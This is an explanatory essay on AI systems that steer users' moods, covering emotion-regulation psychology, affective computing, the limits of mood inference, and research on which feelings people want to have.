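# Should an AI assistant steer its user's mood, and who sets the target?

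## What it means for a system to steer a mood

Some software estimates how its user feels and then picks music, posts or words that change the feeling. A music player might line up slower songs for a listener who seems tense, and a voice assistant might speak more softly to a caller who sounds angry. A system steers a person's mood when it acts in order to change that mood, or when it acts under an objective that rewards changing it. The terms for describing this come mostly from psychology, where researchers have studied for decades how people manage their feelings, and the techniques come from a branch of engineering that dates from the mid-1990s.

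### Moods, emotions and the two scales

A mood is a feeling state that lasts from minutes to days and need not be about anything in particular. An emotion is shorter and is about something, as with fear of a dog or anger at an insult. Meyers, Hu and Tamir (2025) point out in *Cognitive Reappraisal is More Effective for Regulating Emotions than Moods* that irritation can be either. A driver irritated by traffic is feeling an emotion, while someone who wakes up irritated at nothing is in a mood. In *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, Lane (2026) uses duration and cause to tell them apart, drawing on earlier work that compared more than 100 academic definitions with the written answers of 106 people. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice. Lane gives the example of an athlete who has grown irritable with fatigue and then gets angry at an official's decision, when the mood and the emotion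 can feel equally strong.

For anyone trying to change a feeling, it matters which one it is. Meyers and her or his colleagues' experiment is a small demonstration.

Meyers and colleagues had 65 students listen to sad songs with lyrics, which give a listener something to be sad about, and to sad instrumental pieces, which mostly do not. The students then listened again while either reinterpreting what they felt or distracting themselves. On a nine-point scale, reinterpretation cut sadness by 1.71 points for the songs with lyrics and 1.27 for the instrumentals, while distraction worked about equally well on both. The comparison is imprecise, since listeners felt sad about something in particular after only 28% of the lyrical clips, against 20% of the instrumental ones. Still, the results suggest that persuading someone to see their feelings differently may do less for a mood than for an emotion.

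Moods are also hard to trace. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, a review of 25 years of research, describes them as states that people experience without being aware of their source. A person may feel flat after a long session with an app and never connect the two, whereas they would know which post had made them angry.

Researchers usually place both moods and emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) gives resting in a quiet room as an example of low arousal and intense sport as an example of high arousal. In 1980, the psychologist James Russell made the two scales the axes of a plane. Excitement is in the corner for pleasant feelings with high arousal, calm is in the corner for pleasant feelings with low arousal, and tension and fatigue are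 on the unpleasant side.

Engineers like the plane because they can do arithmetic on it. *Copewell* (2026), which describes a mental-wellness system, lists some of the possible calculations: the distance between two states, a person's average position over a week, and how much that position varies. But two numbers leave a lot out. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and activated, so they are close together on the plane, though a frightened person and an angry one may need quite different things. *Sense-Making phase transition framework for Affect* (2026) raises the possibility of mixed states, both pleasant and unpleasant at once, which a single point cannot show. Some systems add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the person feels.

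### Regulating one's own feelings and someone else's

Psychologists call deliberate attempts to change feelings emotion regulation. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define it as attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". James Gross's process model, the standard map of the subject, sorts these attempts by the point at which they step in:

- Situation selection: staying away from a party where an ex will be.
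- Situation modification: starting with the easiest part of a dreaded task.
- Attentional deployment: looking away during the scary part of a film.
- Cognitive change, or reappraisal: treating a rejection letter from a journal as a chance to improve the manuscript.
- Response modulation: keeping a stiff upper lip.

The examples of the film, the letter and the stiff upper lip come from Ochsner's *From the Self to the Social Regulation of Emotion* (2019). McRae and Gross place the five families within a sequence of stages in which a person identifies a need to regulate, selects a strategy, carries it out and monitors whether it worked.

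People who regulate their own mood notice what they feel, decide what they would rather feel, and find out directly whether their efforts helped. A friend who tries to cheer someone up has to guess at the feeling and may have a different idea of what would be better, and only the person being cheered up knows how it went. But that person can tell the friend to stop, or explain that they need a good cry. Software is in roughly the same position as the friend, except that somebody may have defined "better" for it months earlier, for thousands of users at once.

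### From recognizing feelings to acting on them

Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory named the engineering field of affective computing. Her 1995 technical report, *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". A book with the same title followed in 1997. In Sigma Xi's *An Interview with Rosalind W. Picard* (2014), she recalled that nobody serious wanted to be associated with the word "emotion" at the time. Her later essay, also titled *Affective Computing* (2010), mentions a newspaper article about the inventor Manfred Clynes that had caught her eye. Clynes had built a machine that measured how people pressed a button that did not move, and found characteristic patterns for joy, sadness and anger.

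The definition included influence from the start, and so did the scenarios. In the 1995 report, Picard imagines a computer piano teacher that detects a pupil's frustration, slows down and offers encouragement. She also imagines rooms that adjust their light and sound to create a mood, and a digital disc jockey in the car that picks music to suit the driver's mood at the end of the day. She sorted computers by whether they could perceive and express feelings, but not by whether they could induce them. She wrote that computers and all other media already did, and that the open questions were how deliberately, how directly and for what purpose. She also thought that a machine that reads emotions should show people what it is reading.

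Much of the early work was on recognizing emotion, but systems that respond to it came soon after. Picard's *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* describes Media Lab research on sensing and responding to frustration, confusion, interest and distress. Her group built one system that appeared to ease users' frustration by responding to it. Today's systems respond with language models and generated music. Many run in a closed loop, measuring the effect of the last action and adjusting the next one.

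### The loop, step by step

In a repeating loop, the system estimates the mood, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again. Psychologists describe self-control similarly. Lane describes people monitoring an internal state, checking it against a reference value and working to reduce the gap.

In *PAIR*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a conversational assistant to 19 people for two weeks and collected 1,093 sessions. The user tells the assistant about something that happened. A language model estimates valence, arousal and dominance, then chooses among four of Gross's five families (it skips situation selection because the user has picked the event to talk about). The choice depends mainly on how intense the feeling is and how much control the user has over its cause. The model tends to choose response modulation, such as breathing exercises before an exam, when the feeling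 is strong and the cause is uncontrollable, and changing the situation when the feeling is mild and the cause is fixable. The assistant then talks with the user for about ten turns, adjusting its tone of voice, the screen color and the pulse of an on-screen avatar to suit the same target. Afterward, the model estimates the user's state again from the transcript.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MindMelody*, write the comparison step out as a formula. Their system estimates a listener's valence and arousal from electrodes on the scalp, has a language model draw up a plan for the music, generates a short piece, and takes a new reading. It then sets its aim for the next round:

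next aim = estimate + α × (target − estimate)

The term in brackets is the gap between the listener's apparent mood and the target mood. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the system tries to close in one step. At α = 1, it aims directly for the target.

Take a valence scale that runs from −1, very unpleasant, to 1, very pleasant. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, the target is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The gap is 0.4, half of it is 0.2, and so the next aim is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the music works perfectly, the next estimate is 0.4 and the next aim is 0.5, then 0.55, and so on. The remaining gap halves each time; for any α, after n perfect rounds it is (1 − α)ⁿ times the original. If the music does nothing, the estimate stays at 0.2 and the system goes on aiming at 0.4. (All of this assumes that the estimate is right, which is a large assumption.)

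Now suppose the listener wants to stay at 0.2, perhaps because they have come home from a funeral and a subdued evening suits them. The system still estimates 0.2, targets 0.6 and aims next for 0.4. If the listener drifts up to 0.4, the system records progress. With a target of 0.2, the gap would have been zero and the same formula would have left the listener where they were. So a smoothly working loop is no evidence that the system is doing what the person wants. That depends on the target, which the system takes as an input.

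Zhang and colleagues call the mood a system steers toward "the desired target state" but do not say who desires it. In their pilot study, they count a rise in valence as improvement. Quan and colleagues are more wary, and argue that users should be able to express negative emotion "without pressure toward positivity". One of their participants said that sometimes a person just wants something that will listen.

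### Four ways a target arises

A stated target is one that the user names, as when someone asks a music app for an hour of calming songs before a dentist's appointment. *BEAMERS* (2022) describes a research system in which the user first chooses the change in emotion they want, and the system predicts whether each song would bring it about.

An inferred target is one that the system works out from data about the user. For example, a music app might notice that a listener skips loud tracks most nights after ten, take this as a wish to wind down, and start playing quiet ones, though the listener never asked. *MeloTune* (Xu, 2026) describes a released iPhone app that learns how strongly each listener responds to music from skips, completed songs, favorites and volume changes. The app also predicts where the listener's mood is heading and changes the queue when the music no longer fits. That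 is closer to following a mood than to choosing a new one, but a wrong guess about what fits could still change the listener's mood.

A target can also be designer-set, meaning that whoever builds or orders the system fixes it in advance. A company might configure its telephone assistant to calm every angry caller, including those who have good reason to be angry and don't want to be calmed. *ER-EDF* (2026), a framework for voice assistants, sets targets in advance with a table that calls for de-escalation when negative feelings are strong, validation when they are milder, and sharing or maintaining when feelings are positive. *Copewell* has a gentler version, in which the system can measure how far a user is from "a neutral or positive baseline". This measure also reflects a choice, because it treats a low mood as something to correct.

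An implicit target is a mood that nobody chose but that an objective favors. If a feed ranks posts by how long people stay, and mildly indignant people stay longer, the ranking will drift toward posts that make them indignant, even if nobody wrote indignation into the code or a company memo. Unlike the update rule, the feed has no target number to inspect, so the target shows up only in what the system tends to do.

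In real products, even when the user states a target, the app and the developer can set part of it. For example, a user might ask to feel calmer, the app might infer how calm, and the developer might have ruled out anything that sounds like a lullaby.

### Whether to steer, and who decides where

Whether a system should steer its user's mood is a separate question from who should set the target. A person may want help with a bad mood but object to the mood the system aims for, or may agree that calm would be nice but not want a spreadsheet program to work on it. Picard (1999), in *Affective Computing for HCI*, thought that some machines are useful as rigid tools and that it is fine to keep them that way. *ER-EDF* contains a small version of the same decision, since it gives neutral states no regulation goal, but its designers still decide when to leave a person alone.

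Any reply shifts the user's mood a little, so not steering cannot mean having no effect. A curt error message annoys people, a correct answer at midnight relieves them, and an honest reply about a failed exam will probably make the evening worse. The dispute is about whether an assistant should aim to change the user's mood. Psychologists draw a similar line for people. The textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation* notes that going to class does not count as situation selection, however it makes a student feel, because the student does not go there to feel something.

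Steering is harder to identify in software, because a system's objective can lead it to change a user's mood without anyone intending that. The definition of steering therefore covers systems that run under an objective that rewards a change of mood, as well as those built to produce one. It also covers some things that hardly anyone minds, such as an assistant breaking bad news gently so that it hurts less. Calling this steering doesn't settle whether the assistant should do it.

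## How systems infer a mood, and how far they can be trusted

To steer a mood, a system first needs an estimate of it. Nobody can measure a mood directly, so engineers record something else, such as a face or a pulse, and train a model to connect the recording with a label. The meaning of the model's output depends on the labels it was trained on. A model trained on strangers' descriptions of faces predicts how a stranger would describe a face, which may not be how the person feels.

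### Poses, guesses and self-reports

The simplest way to get a labeled photograph of anger is to ask someone to look angry. Many early face-reading systems learned from posed pictures like this, according to *Emotional privacy*, Prégent's (2026) doctoral thesis on the technology. *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* compares reading such a pose to reading a "human emoticon", whereas everyday faces are more ambiguous. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderately reliable faces for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

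Large emotion datasets usually rely on observers, who watch a clip or read a message and label what they think the person felt. Observers tend to agree with one another more than with the person they are judging. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) analyzed customer-service chats and found agreement of about 0.21 between customers' own labels and those of observers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Some customers who reported annoyance seemed neutral to the observers.

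Self-reports at least come from the person who has the feeling, but they have faults too. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, point out that people have to translate a feeling into words, which some find very hard, and that a person can be in an emotional state without noticing it. They also object to using the word "accuracy" when a model's output matches a label, because a match means only that two judgments agree, and both could be wrong.

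### Six kinds of signal

Face-reading software takes video from a camera, scores the movement of particular muscles, such as those that raise the brows, and combines the scores into a figure for joy, sadness and so on. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, ran a commercial program of this kind on 148 Korean adults who were watching funny, frightening and sad clips. The program and a human rater agreed closely on which faces looked joyful. Feelings were harder to get at. The correlation between participants' facial scores and their own ratings was 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety. For sadness it was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. (Participants gave their ratings after a long run of clips, with screenshots to remind them, which may have weakened the match.)

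The program also misclassified some people's normal appearance as emotion. It could label someone sad because of their eyebrow shape or makeup, or afraid because their eyes were naturally large. Choi and colleagues found these cases by hand and excluded them, but a company whose app has a million users would probably skip that step.

Voice models work from the sound of speech and usually learn from listeners' ratings. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained one on podcasts and tested it on monologues by people who had rated their own feelings just after speaking. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For arousal, the model scored 0.65 against listeners' ratings of how people sounded in other podcasts and 0.48 against listeners' ratings of the monologues, so the change of speakers and recordings reduced agreement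 somewhat. Agreement fell to 0.03 when the model was compared with the speakers' own ratings of how aroused they felt, and the human listeners did no better.

Words are a better guide to valence. In the same experiment, two models given transcripts of the monologues scored above 0.6 against observers' ratings of valence and about 0.3 against the speakers' own. The language model gpt-oss-20B, with no special training, scored 0.34. It scored 0.8 on monologues about things that mattered a great deal to the speaker and close to zero on trivial ones. That is encouraging for assistants that hear about serious personal matters such as a divorce, but less so for those that handle routine problems. However, the same language model also rated how much each topic mattered, and El-Tawil and colleagues checked only a tenth of those ratings, looking for obvious errors.

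Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Five language models from 2024 or earlier then labeled the same posts. Averaged over the categories, 38% of the models' labels matched the writer's, and the models found half of the labels the writer had chosen. Their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines those two measures, was 0.40, compared with 0.28 for human strangers and 0.32 for strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race. The models beat people, so human performance is not an upper limit, and newer models may do better. The task was also easier than inferring a mood, because the writers labeled what each post expressed, which may differ from how they felt for the rest of the day.

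Wearable sensors detect the pulse by shining light into the skin, or measure the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweat. The labels used to train these systems are often self-ratings, or the emotion that an experimenter chose a film or piece of music to evoke. Pulse and skin conductivity are better indicators of arousal than of the kind of feeling. A racing heart might come from dread or from climbing stairs. Barrett and colleagues found that bodily measurements do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another.

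Brain recordings use electrodes that measure voltages at the scalp, as in the music system MindMelody, or light sensors that track oxygen in the blood. Zhao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Wearable Music2Emotion*, built a headband that does both and also records the pulse. Twenty people wore it in a shielded room, listening to AI-generated music with their eyes closed and rating each piece. A model used all the signals to classify each recording as high or low in valence and high or low in arousal. It was right 66% of the time on valence and 72% on arousal for people whose data it had never seen, compared with 68% and 71% for people whose data it had trained on. The model was therefore about as accurate on new people, but they were similar to the people it had trained on, since everyone was a young or early-middle-aged Chinese adult wearing the same device in the same room. With the pulse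 alone, accuracy was 65% on valence and 67% on arousal. Random guessing would be right half the time, and always giving the more common answer could do better.

Phones and apps record typing, scrolling, skipped songs and the hours at which someone is active. Slow typing may reflect a low mood, or the person may be distracted. Developers can train models on self-reports here too, but they often use a substitute measure. Prégent describes a film recommender that counts clicks because it has no record of whether anyone enjoyed the film. A model trained this way predicts clicks, and calling its output a mood or a wish assumes that clicks reflect one.

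### The dispute over faces

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether each of a few basic emotions has its own facial expression that people everywhere share. Most companies in the field adopted the view that it does. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, drawing on a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.31.

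People also make these faces for other reasons. In two studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 in one and 25 of 119 in the other gave the full smile, with wrinkles around the eyes, that supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighters said they were. Barrett and colleagues concluded that these expressions are too unreliable to justify inferring anyone's emotional state from them, though they did not think faces were meaningless.

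Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), whose earlier analysis the review had used, found an average co-occurrence of only 0.13 for complete expressions. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from their data, arguing that the association was larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

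Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a large correlation. A correlation of 0.31 is respectable in social psychology, and it is good evidence that facial expressions and feelings are connected. But one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other (0.31² ≈ 0.10), so a system that infers mood from a face can easily be wrong about a particular person at a particular time.

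Facial expressions predict feelings much better when averaged over many people. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 webcam reactions to 2,185 short videos from people told to react expressively. The correlation between a single American's face and the average feelings that Americans reported about a video was 0.26. For a single Japanese face it was 0.14. When faces were averaged across participants, the estimated correlations rose to 0.70 for the American faces and 0.80 for the Japanese ones. A studio testing a comedy on a full cinema could therefore learn a good deal from the audience's faces, but a music app with one listener can't average across people.

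In the same data, models trained on American faces did worse on Japanese ones, and vice versa, largely because the Japanese participants showed similar feelings less intensely. Rescaling the expressions within each country recovered much of the lost performance. But the labels also differed, which rescaling would not fix. Ratings of valence for the same videos correlated at 0.74 between the English and Japanese surveys, while ratings of arousal were essentially unrelated. The Japanese sample was only 61 people, so the figures for Japan are rough.

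Other comparisons also find that facial expressions keep only part of their meaning across cultures. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that expressions preserved 63% of their meaning across six countries. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in a small-scale society in Tanzania read faces in the supposedly universal way.

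### What 80% accuracy means for one user

Suppose an app has 1,000 users and 100 of them (10%) are in a low mood. Its mood reader assesses each person once and is right 80% of the time, both for people in a low mood and for everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, and 80% is higher than the headband's accuracy.

The reader flags 80 of the 100 people in a low mood. It also flags 20% of the other 900, which is 180 people. The share of flagged people who really are in a low mood is

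80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 0.31

So about 31% of the flags are correct, and the other 69% are for people who are not in a low mood, because those people outnumber the ones who are by nine to one. If the mood reader were right 95% of the time in both groups, 68% of its flags would be correct. If it were right 66% of the time, which is the headband's overall accuracy for valence, only 18% of its flags would be correct.

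Errors in reading mood tend to repeat. If the shape of someone's eyebrows registers as sadness today, it will probably do so again tomorrow. Repeated readings therefore help less than they would if the errors were independent, in which case two flags in a row would be correct 64% of the time.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the app does next. Queuing a slower song will hardly bother someone who was fine, but telling 180 contented people that they seem down might upset a few of them.

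### The mood someone is in and the mood they want

An app can at least check its estimate of a user's current mood by asking how the user feels and comparing the answer. The answer is imperfect, for the reasons Barrett and colleagues give, but it is evidence about the mood itself.

When the app infers a desired mood from past behavior, it has no such check. A listener who skips loud tracks after ten at night may want to wind down, but she may also have a baby asleep next door or be sick of those tracks. If the app switches to quiet songs and she skips fewer of them, that confirms a prediction about skipping, but it fits all three explanations and doesn't show which mood she wants. If the app then plays only quiet songs after ten, it also stops collecting evidence about the nights when she would have liked something loud.

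Knowing that someone likes a song isn't enough to tell how it makes them feel. Zhao and colleagues had listeners rate how much they liked each piece separately from how pleasant it made them feel, because some people enjoy music that makes them sad. The two ratings correlated at 0.60. An app that treated liking as a wish to feel good would be right fairly often, but it would misread someone who chose a sad song on purpose.

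A company could ask a sample of its users what mood they wanted and train a model on the answers. This would check how well the model does on average. It could still be wrong about a particular user in the way the base-rate example shows, and the way to find out is to ask that user. Once they answer, the system has a stated target and doesn't need the inferred one.

### If the reader were perfect

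Better sensors and models may remove many of these errors. Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies*, supposes that they do, and argues that a reliable real-time reader would cause harm because of its reliability. Someone who is still irritated can soften their voice, apologise and mean it, committing to an attitude they do not yet fully feel. If a device reveals their irritation to the other person, the apology may fail. Similarly, a nurse may hide worry from a patient, or a teacher may hide frustration from a struggling pupil. These practices need feelings to stay partly hidden, so Prégent concludes that accuracy alone does not justify using such a system.

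One reply is that manners would adapt, as they have to other technologies. Prégent answers that the new manners could not do the same job, because people could no longer take responsibility for a stance before their feelings matched it. This seems too strong. Old friends can often tell that someone apologizing is still irritated, and they accept the apology anyway. Knowing about the irritation does less harm than treating it as decisive evidence of whether the person is sincere. People might well treat a machine's reading as decisive, but that is a prediction about behavior, which a thought experiment can't confirm.

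The argument also depends on who sees the reading. In the main examples somebody else sees it, such as the person receiving the apology, the patient or the teacher's supervisor. A music player that detects its owner's mood and doesn't share it exposes nothing to other people, and Prégent says only that voluntary self-monitoring raises "distinct concerns". Part of the argument still applies to a private assistant. A user waiting for test results may be frightened and trying not to give in to it, but say that they are fine and would like to get on with their tax return. An assistant that detects the fear and starts to console them overrides the way they chose to handle it. Even if its reading is accurate, the user's request is better evidence of what they want.

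## Which moods people want to be in

Some of the systems described so far, including MindMelody and Copewell, treat a more pleasant mood as a better one. This is a reasonable guess about a stranger, since most people want to feel good most of the time. However, Riediger (2015) describes research in which participants said, in 15% of their reports, that they wanted to keep or strengthen a bad feeling or dampen a good one. On those occasions, a system that always aimed for a more pleasant mood would have worked against what they wanted.

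### Choosing anger because it is useful

Maya Tamir, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studies people who choose unpleasant emotions. *Hedonic and instrumental motives in anger regulation* (Tamir, Mitchell and Gross, 2008) compares the wish to feel good with the wish to do well at something. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Anger*, participants expected to play either *Soldier of Fortune*, a shooting game, or *Diner Dash*, a game in which the player guides a waitress serving customers. They rated how much they would like to do various activities before playing, such as listening to angry music or recalling a time when they had been angry. People expecting the shooting game preferred the activities that would make them angry, while people expecting the waitress game preferred pleasant ones.

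The researchers then made some participants angry and others excited, left the rest neutral, and had everyone play both games. The angry players killed more enemies than the others but were no better at serving customers, so the people who wanted to be angry before the shooting game had good reason to.

People also seek useful emotions for tasks other than killing imaginary soldiers. In *Evidence for utilitarian motives in emotion regulation* (2013), people sought anger when they expected it to help in a negotiation. Tamir and Ford (2012) add that people want happiness more when they are about to collaborate. Tamir's explanation, in *What Do People Want to Feel and Why?*, is that people prefer a useful emotion to a pleasant one when the future benefits outweigh the immediate ones.

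People will also choose anger for somebody else. *Instrumental Motives in Emotion Regulation of One's Own and Others' Anger* (Nozaki and Kobayashi, 2024) reports two preregistered studies with European Americans and Japanese. Both groups preferred angrier material before an aggressive game than before a peaceful one, when choosing for themselves in the first study and for a partner in the second. European Americans preferred it somewhat more, but the difference was not large or robust.

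An assistant that steers a user's mood is like a person choosing a mood for a partner. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to help her prepare for a call to a landlord who has kept her deposit for no good reason. If the assistant detects anger and calms her down, she may feel better but then settle for half the money. *Helping to Feel Better or Do Better?* makes the same distinction for help between people, where the best way to handle someone's feelings may depend on whether the aim is relief or getting something done.

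### Feeling good and feeling right

Tamir and her colleagues also asked whether happier people are those who feel good or those who feel what they want to feel. For *The secret to happiness* (2017), they surveyed 2,324 people in eight countries: the United States, Brazil, China, Ghana, Germany, Israel, Poland and Singapore. He and Sahi (2020), in *Is Happiness Feeling What’s “Right”?*, describe the questionnaire. Participants rated how often they felt each of 18 emotions, including love, calmness, contempt and hatred, and how often they wanted to feel it. Both scales ran from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time). The measure of interest was the distance between the two answers:

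discrepancy = |desired − experienced|

Someone has a discrepancy of 2 whether they want anger at 3 and feel it at 1 or want it at 1 and feel it at 3. People with smaller discrepancies tended to be more satisfied with their lives and to have fewer symptoms of depression. This pattern held for unpleasant emotions as well as pleasant ones, and even for people who wanted to feel worse than they did. It also held after the researchers controlled for how much people felt and wanted each emotion. The main exception was in China and Ghana, where the pattern did not hold for the group of emotions that includes love and trust.

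This discrepancy is the size of the gap in MindMelody's formula when the target is what the person wants to feel. The survey can't show that a system would make anyone happier by closing that gap. Depressed people may be dissatisfied with most things, including their feelings, and contented people may want the feelings they already have. The list of emotions also left out sadness, fear and guilt, which are among the feelings a mood app is most likely to try to remove. On average, participants wanted more love, excitement and calm than they had, and less anger, so aiming for more pleasant feelings would have matched the typical participant's wishes, though not everyone's.

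### Excitement or calm

People who want a pleasant mood may want different kinds. Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford University, distinguishes the feelings people have from those they would like to have, which she calls ideal affect. In *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (2006), Tsai, Knutson and Fung compared the ideal affect of European Americans, Asian Americans and Hong Kong Chinese, controlling for how people actually felt. Both American groups valued excitement and similar states more than the Hong Kong Chinese did. The Hong Kong Chinese and the Asian Americans valued calm more than the European Americans did. In all three groups, a larger difference between ideal and actual feelings was associated with more depression.

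Excitement and calm are both pleasant, so a system that scores only valence can't tell them apart. A company might test its app on Americans, find that lively music raises their valence, and make lively music the default everywhere. A user in Hong Kong who wanted a quiet evening could end up cheerful and overstimulated, and the app would count that as a success.

The default might also change what people want. Tsai and colleagues, in *Learning What Feelings to Desire* (2007), found that popular American storybooks showed more excitement than Taiwanese ones, and that reading preschoolers an exciting story rather than a calm one shifted their preferences toward exciting activities. If an app can do the same to adults over several years, then users' eventual agreement with its default is poor evidence that the default was right to begin with. (Whether it can is a guess; the children heard a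 story in a single experiment.)

Setting the default by country would help less than it seems, because any country has plenty of people who value openness to change and plenty who value tradition, and the two groups want different moods. Tamir and Schwartz, in *Desired emotions across cultures*, report that people who valued openness to change, which includes directing their own lives, wanted more interest and excitement. People who valued tradition wanted more calm and less fear.

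### Why depressed people choose sad songs

Depressed people's preferences may be the hardest to interpret. In *Sad as a Matter of Choice?*, Millgram, Joormann and colleagues (2015) ran three experiments with students, about half of whom had depression according to a clinical interview. In the first, 61 women saw sad, happy and neutral pictures for two seconds each, and after each one chose whether to see it again or look at a black screen. On average, the depressed women chose to see 5.4 of the ten sad pictures again, and the others chose 3.6. Both groups chose to see nearly all the happy pictures again.

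In the second experiment, 65 women heard short excerpts from two sad, two happy and two neutral pieces, and picked one to hear in full. Of the depressed women, 62% chose sad music, compared with 24% of the others. In the third experiment, 61 students learned to reinterpret a picture to feel more or less strongly about it, then chose which to do. Depressed students chose to strengthen their reaction to sad pictures 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the rest, though the two groups were about equally good at changing their feelings in the direction they chose.

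Millgram and colleagues concluded that depressed people are more motivated than others to feel sad, perhaps because sadness is familiar or confirms how they see themselves. But even the depressed women in the first experiment reported little desire to feel sad. They averaged 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.4 for the other women.

Sad music also tends to be slow and quiet. In *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?*, Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2019) suspected that this was why depressed people chose it. They repeated the music experiment with 76 women, half of them depressed, and asked them to explain their choices. Sad music was chosen by 21 of the 38 depressed women and five of the 38 others. Of those 21 depressed women, 13 said that it was relaxing, calming or soothing, and only three mentioned anything dark, sad or pensive.

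The depressed women also reported less sadness and more happiness with their chosen music than they had at the start. That comparison is weak because the researchers converted the earlier ratings from a different scale. In *Depression, Music Choice, and Affective Outcomes in Daily Life* (Yoon, 2020), 77 people chose happy or sad songs over three days and rated their feelings before and after. Sad songs left people more relaxed but less happy, whether or not they were depressed. So sad music seems to calm people, but it probably doesn't cheer them up.

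A wish for calm doesn't fully explain the depressed women's choices either. Yoon and colleagues also played the women pairs of film-music clips. When both clips were low in energy but one was sad and the other happy, depressed women chose the sad one 43% of the time and the others 20%. If the women had chosen only for low energy, the two groups should have picked the sad clip about equally often.

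Neither set of music choices included a category of clips picked for being calm and pleasant. Mizrahi Lakan, Millgram and Tamir, in *Desired Sadness, Happiness, Fear and Calmness in Depression*, added one. They had 36 depressed and 36 nondepressed students choose between pairs of sad, happy, frightening and calm clips. The figures are the share of its comparisons that each kind of clip won:

| Kind of clip | Depressed | Not depressed |
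|---|---|---|
| Calm | 72% | 65% |
| Sad | 51% | 38% |
| Happy | 42% | 63% |
| Frightening | 35% | 33% |

The groups differed reliably only on the sad and happy clips. The depressed students clearly preferred calm music, which supports Yoon's interpretation. But they still chose sad music more than the other students did when calm music was available, so a weaker version of Millgram's interpretation is still plausible.

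### One choice, two targets

Now take a music app that sees only the choice. A user passes over Offenbach's can-can and plays Barber's *Adagio for Strings*, both of which were among Millgram's clips. The app estimates her valence at −0.3 and closes half the gap in each round. If it takes the choice as a wish for sadness, it might set the target valence at −0.6. If it takes it as a wish for calm, it might set the target at 0.4. MindMelody's formula then gives

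sadness: −0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.6 + 0.3) = −0.45

calm: −0.3 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.05

The same song would lead the app to try to make her feel worse under one reading and better under the other. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, as with the listener who skips loud tracks at night.

Offering her something calm and pleasant would help, as it did in Mizrahi Lakan's experiment. Asking her what mood she wants would also help, though her answer may not match what she plays. The depressed students in that experiment said they wanted calm and happiness far more than sadness, but they chose sad clips about as often as happy ones. They may not have known what they wanted, or may have been reluctant to say it. Or they may have wanted to be happy in general without wanting to hear cheerful music like a can-can.

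### Trying to be happy

Aiming for happiness can also backfire. In an experiment by Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (*Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?*, 2011), some participants read a made-up newspaper article about the benefits of happiness, while others read a version that praised something else. Everyone then watched either a happy or a sad film clip. After the happy clip, the people who had read about happiness felt less happy than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. The sad clip produced no such difference, presumably because people don't expect a sad clip to make them happy. In a separate survey, women who valued happiness more reported lower wellbeing, but only if their lives had little stress and they had less reason to be unhappy.

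Later studies narrowed the claim. Ford and colleagues (2015), in *Culture Shapes Whether the Pursuit of Happiness Predicts Higher or Lower Well-Being*, found the negative association in the United States, none in Germany, and a positive one in Russia and East Asia. They suggest that people in Russia and East Asia pursue happiness more through other people. The negative association also came partly from the questionnaire, which mixed wanting to be happy with worrying about whether one is happy enough. Zerwas and colleagues separated the two in *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024) and found that only the worry was associated with lower wellbeing.

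The survey finding therefore holds for people who keep checking on their happiness and finding it inadequate, at least in the United States. It doesn't show that the checking makes them unhappy, since unhappy people have more reason to check. The experiment does provide evidence about cause, but it used a small sample of women and a single happy clip, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result is a reason for a mood app to be careful with daily happiness scores and reminders to feel good. Quietly playing a song someone likes seems less likely to cause the problem.

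### When a painful feeling fits

Philosophers also ask whether a feeling fits its object, apart from whether people want it or benefit from it. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), call an emotion fitting when its object has the features the emotion presents it as having. Fear presents something as dangerous, so fear of a charging bull is fitting and fear of a bull in a painting is not. Grief presents a death as a great loss, so it is fitting if the death was one, however much the grief hurts. An emotion can also be the right kind for its object but too strong or too weak.

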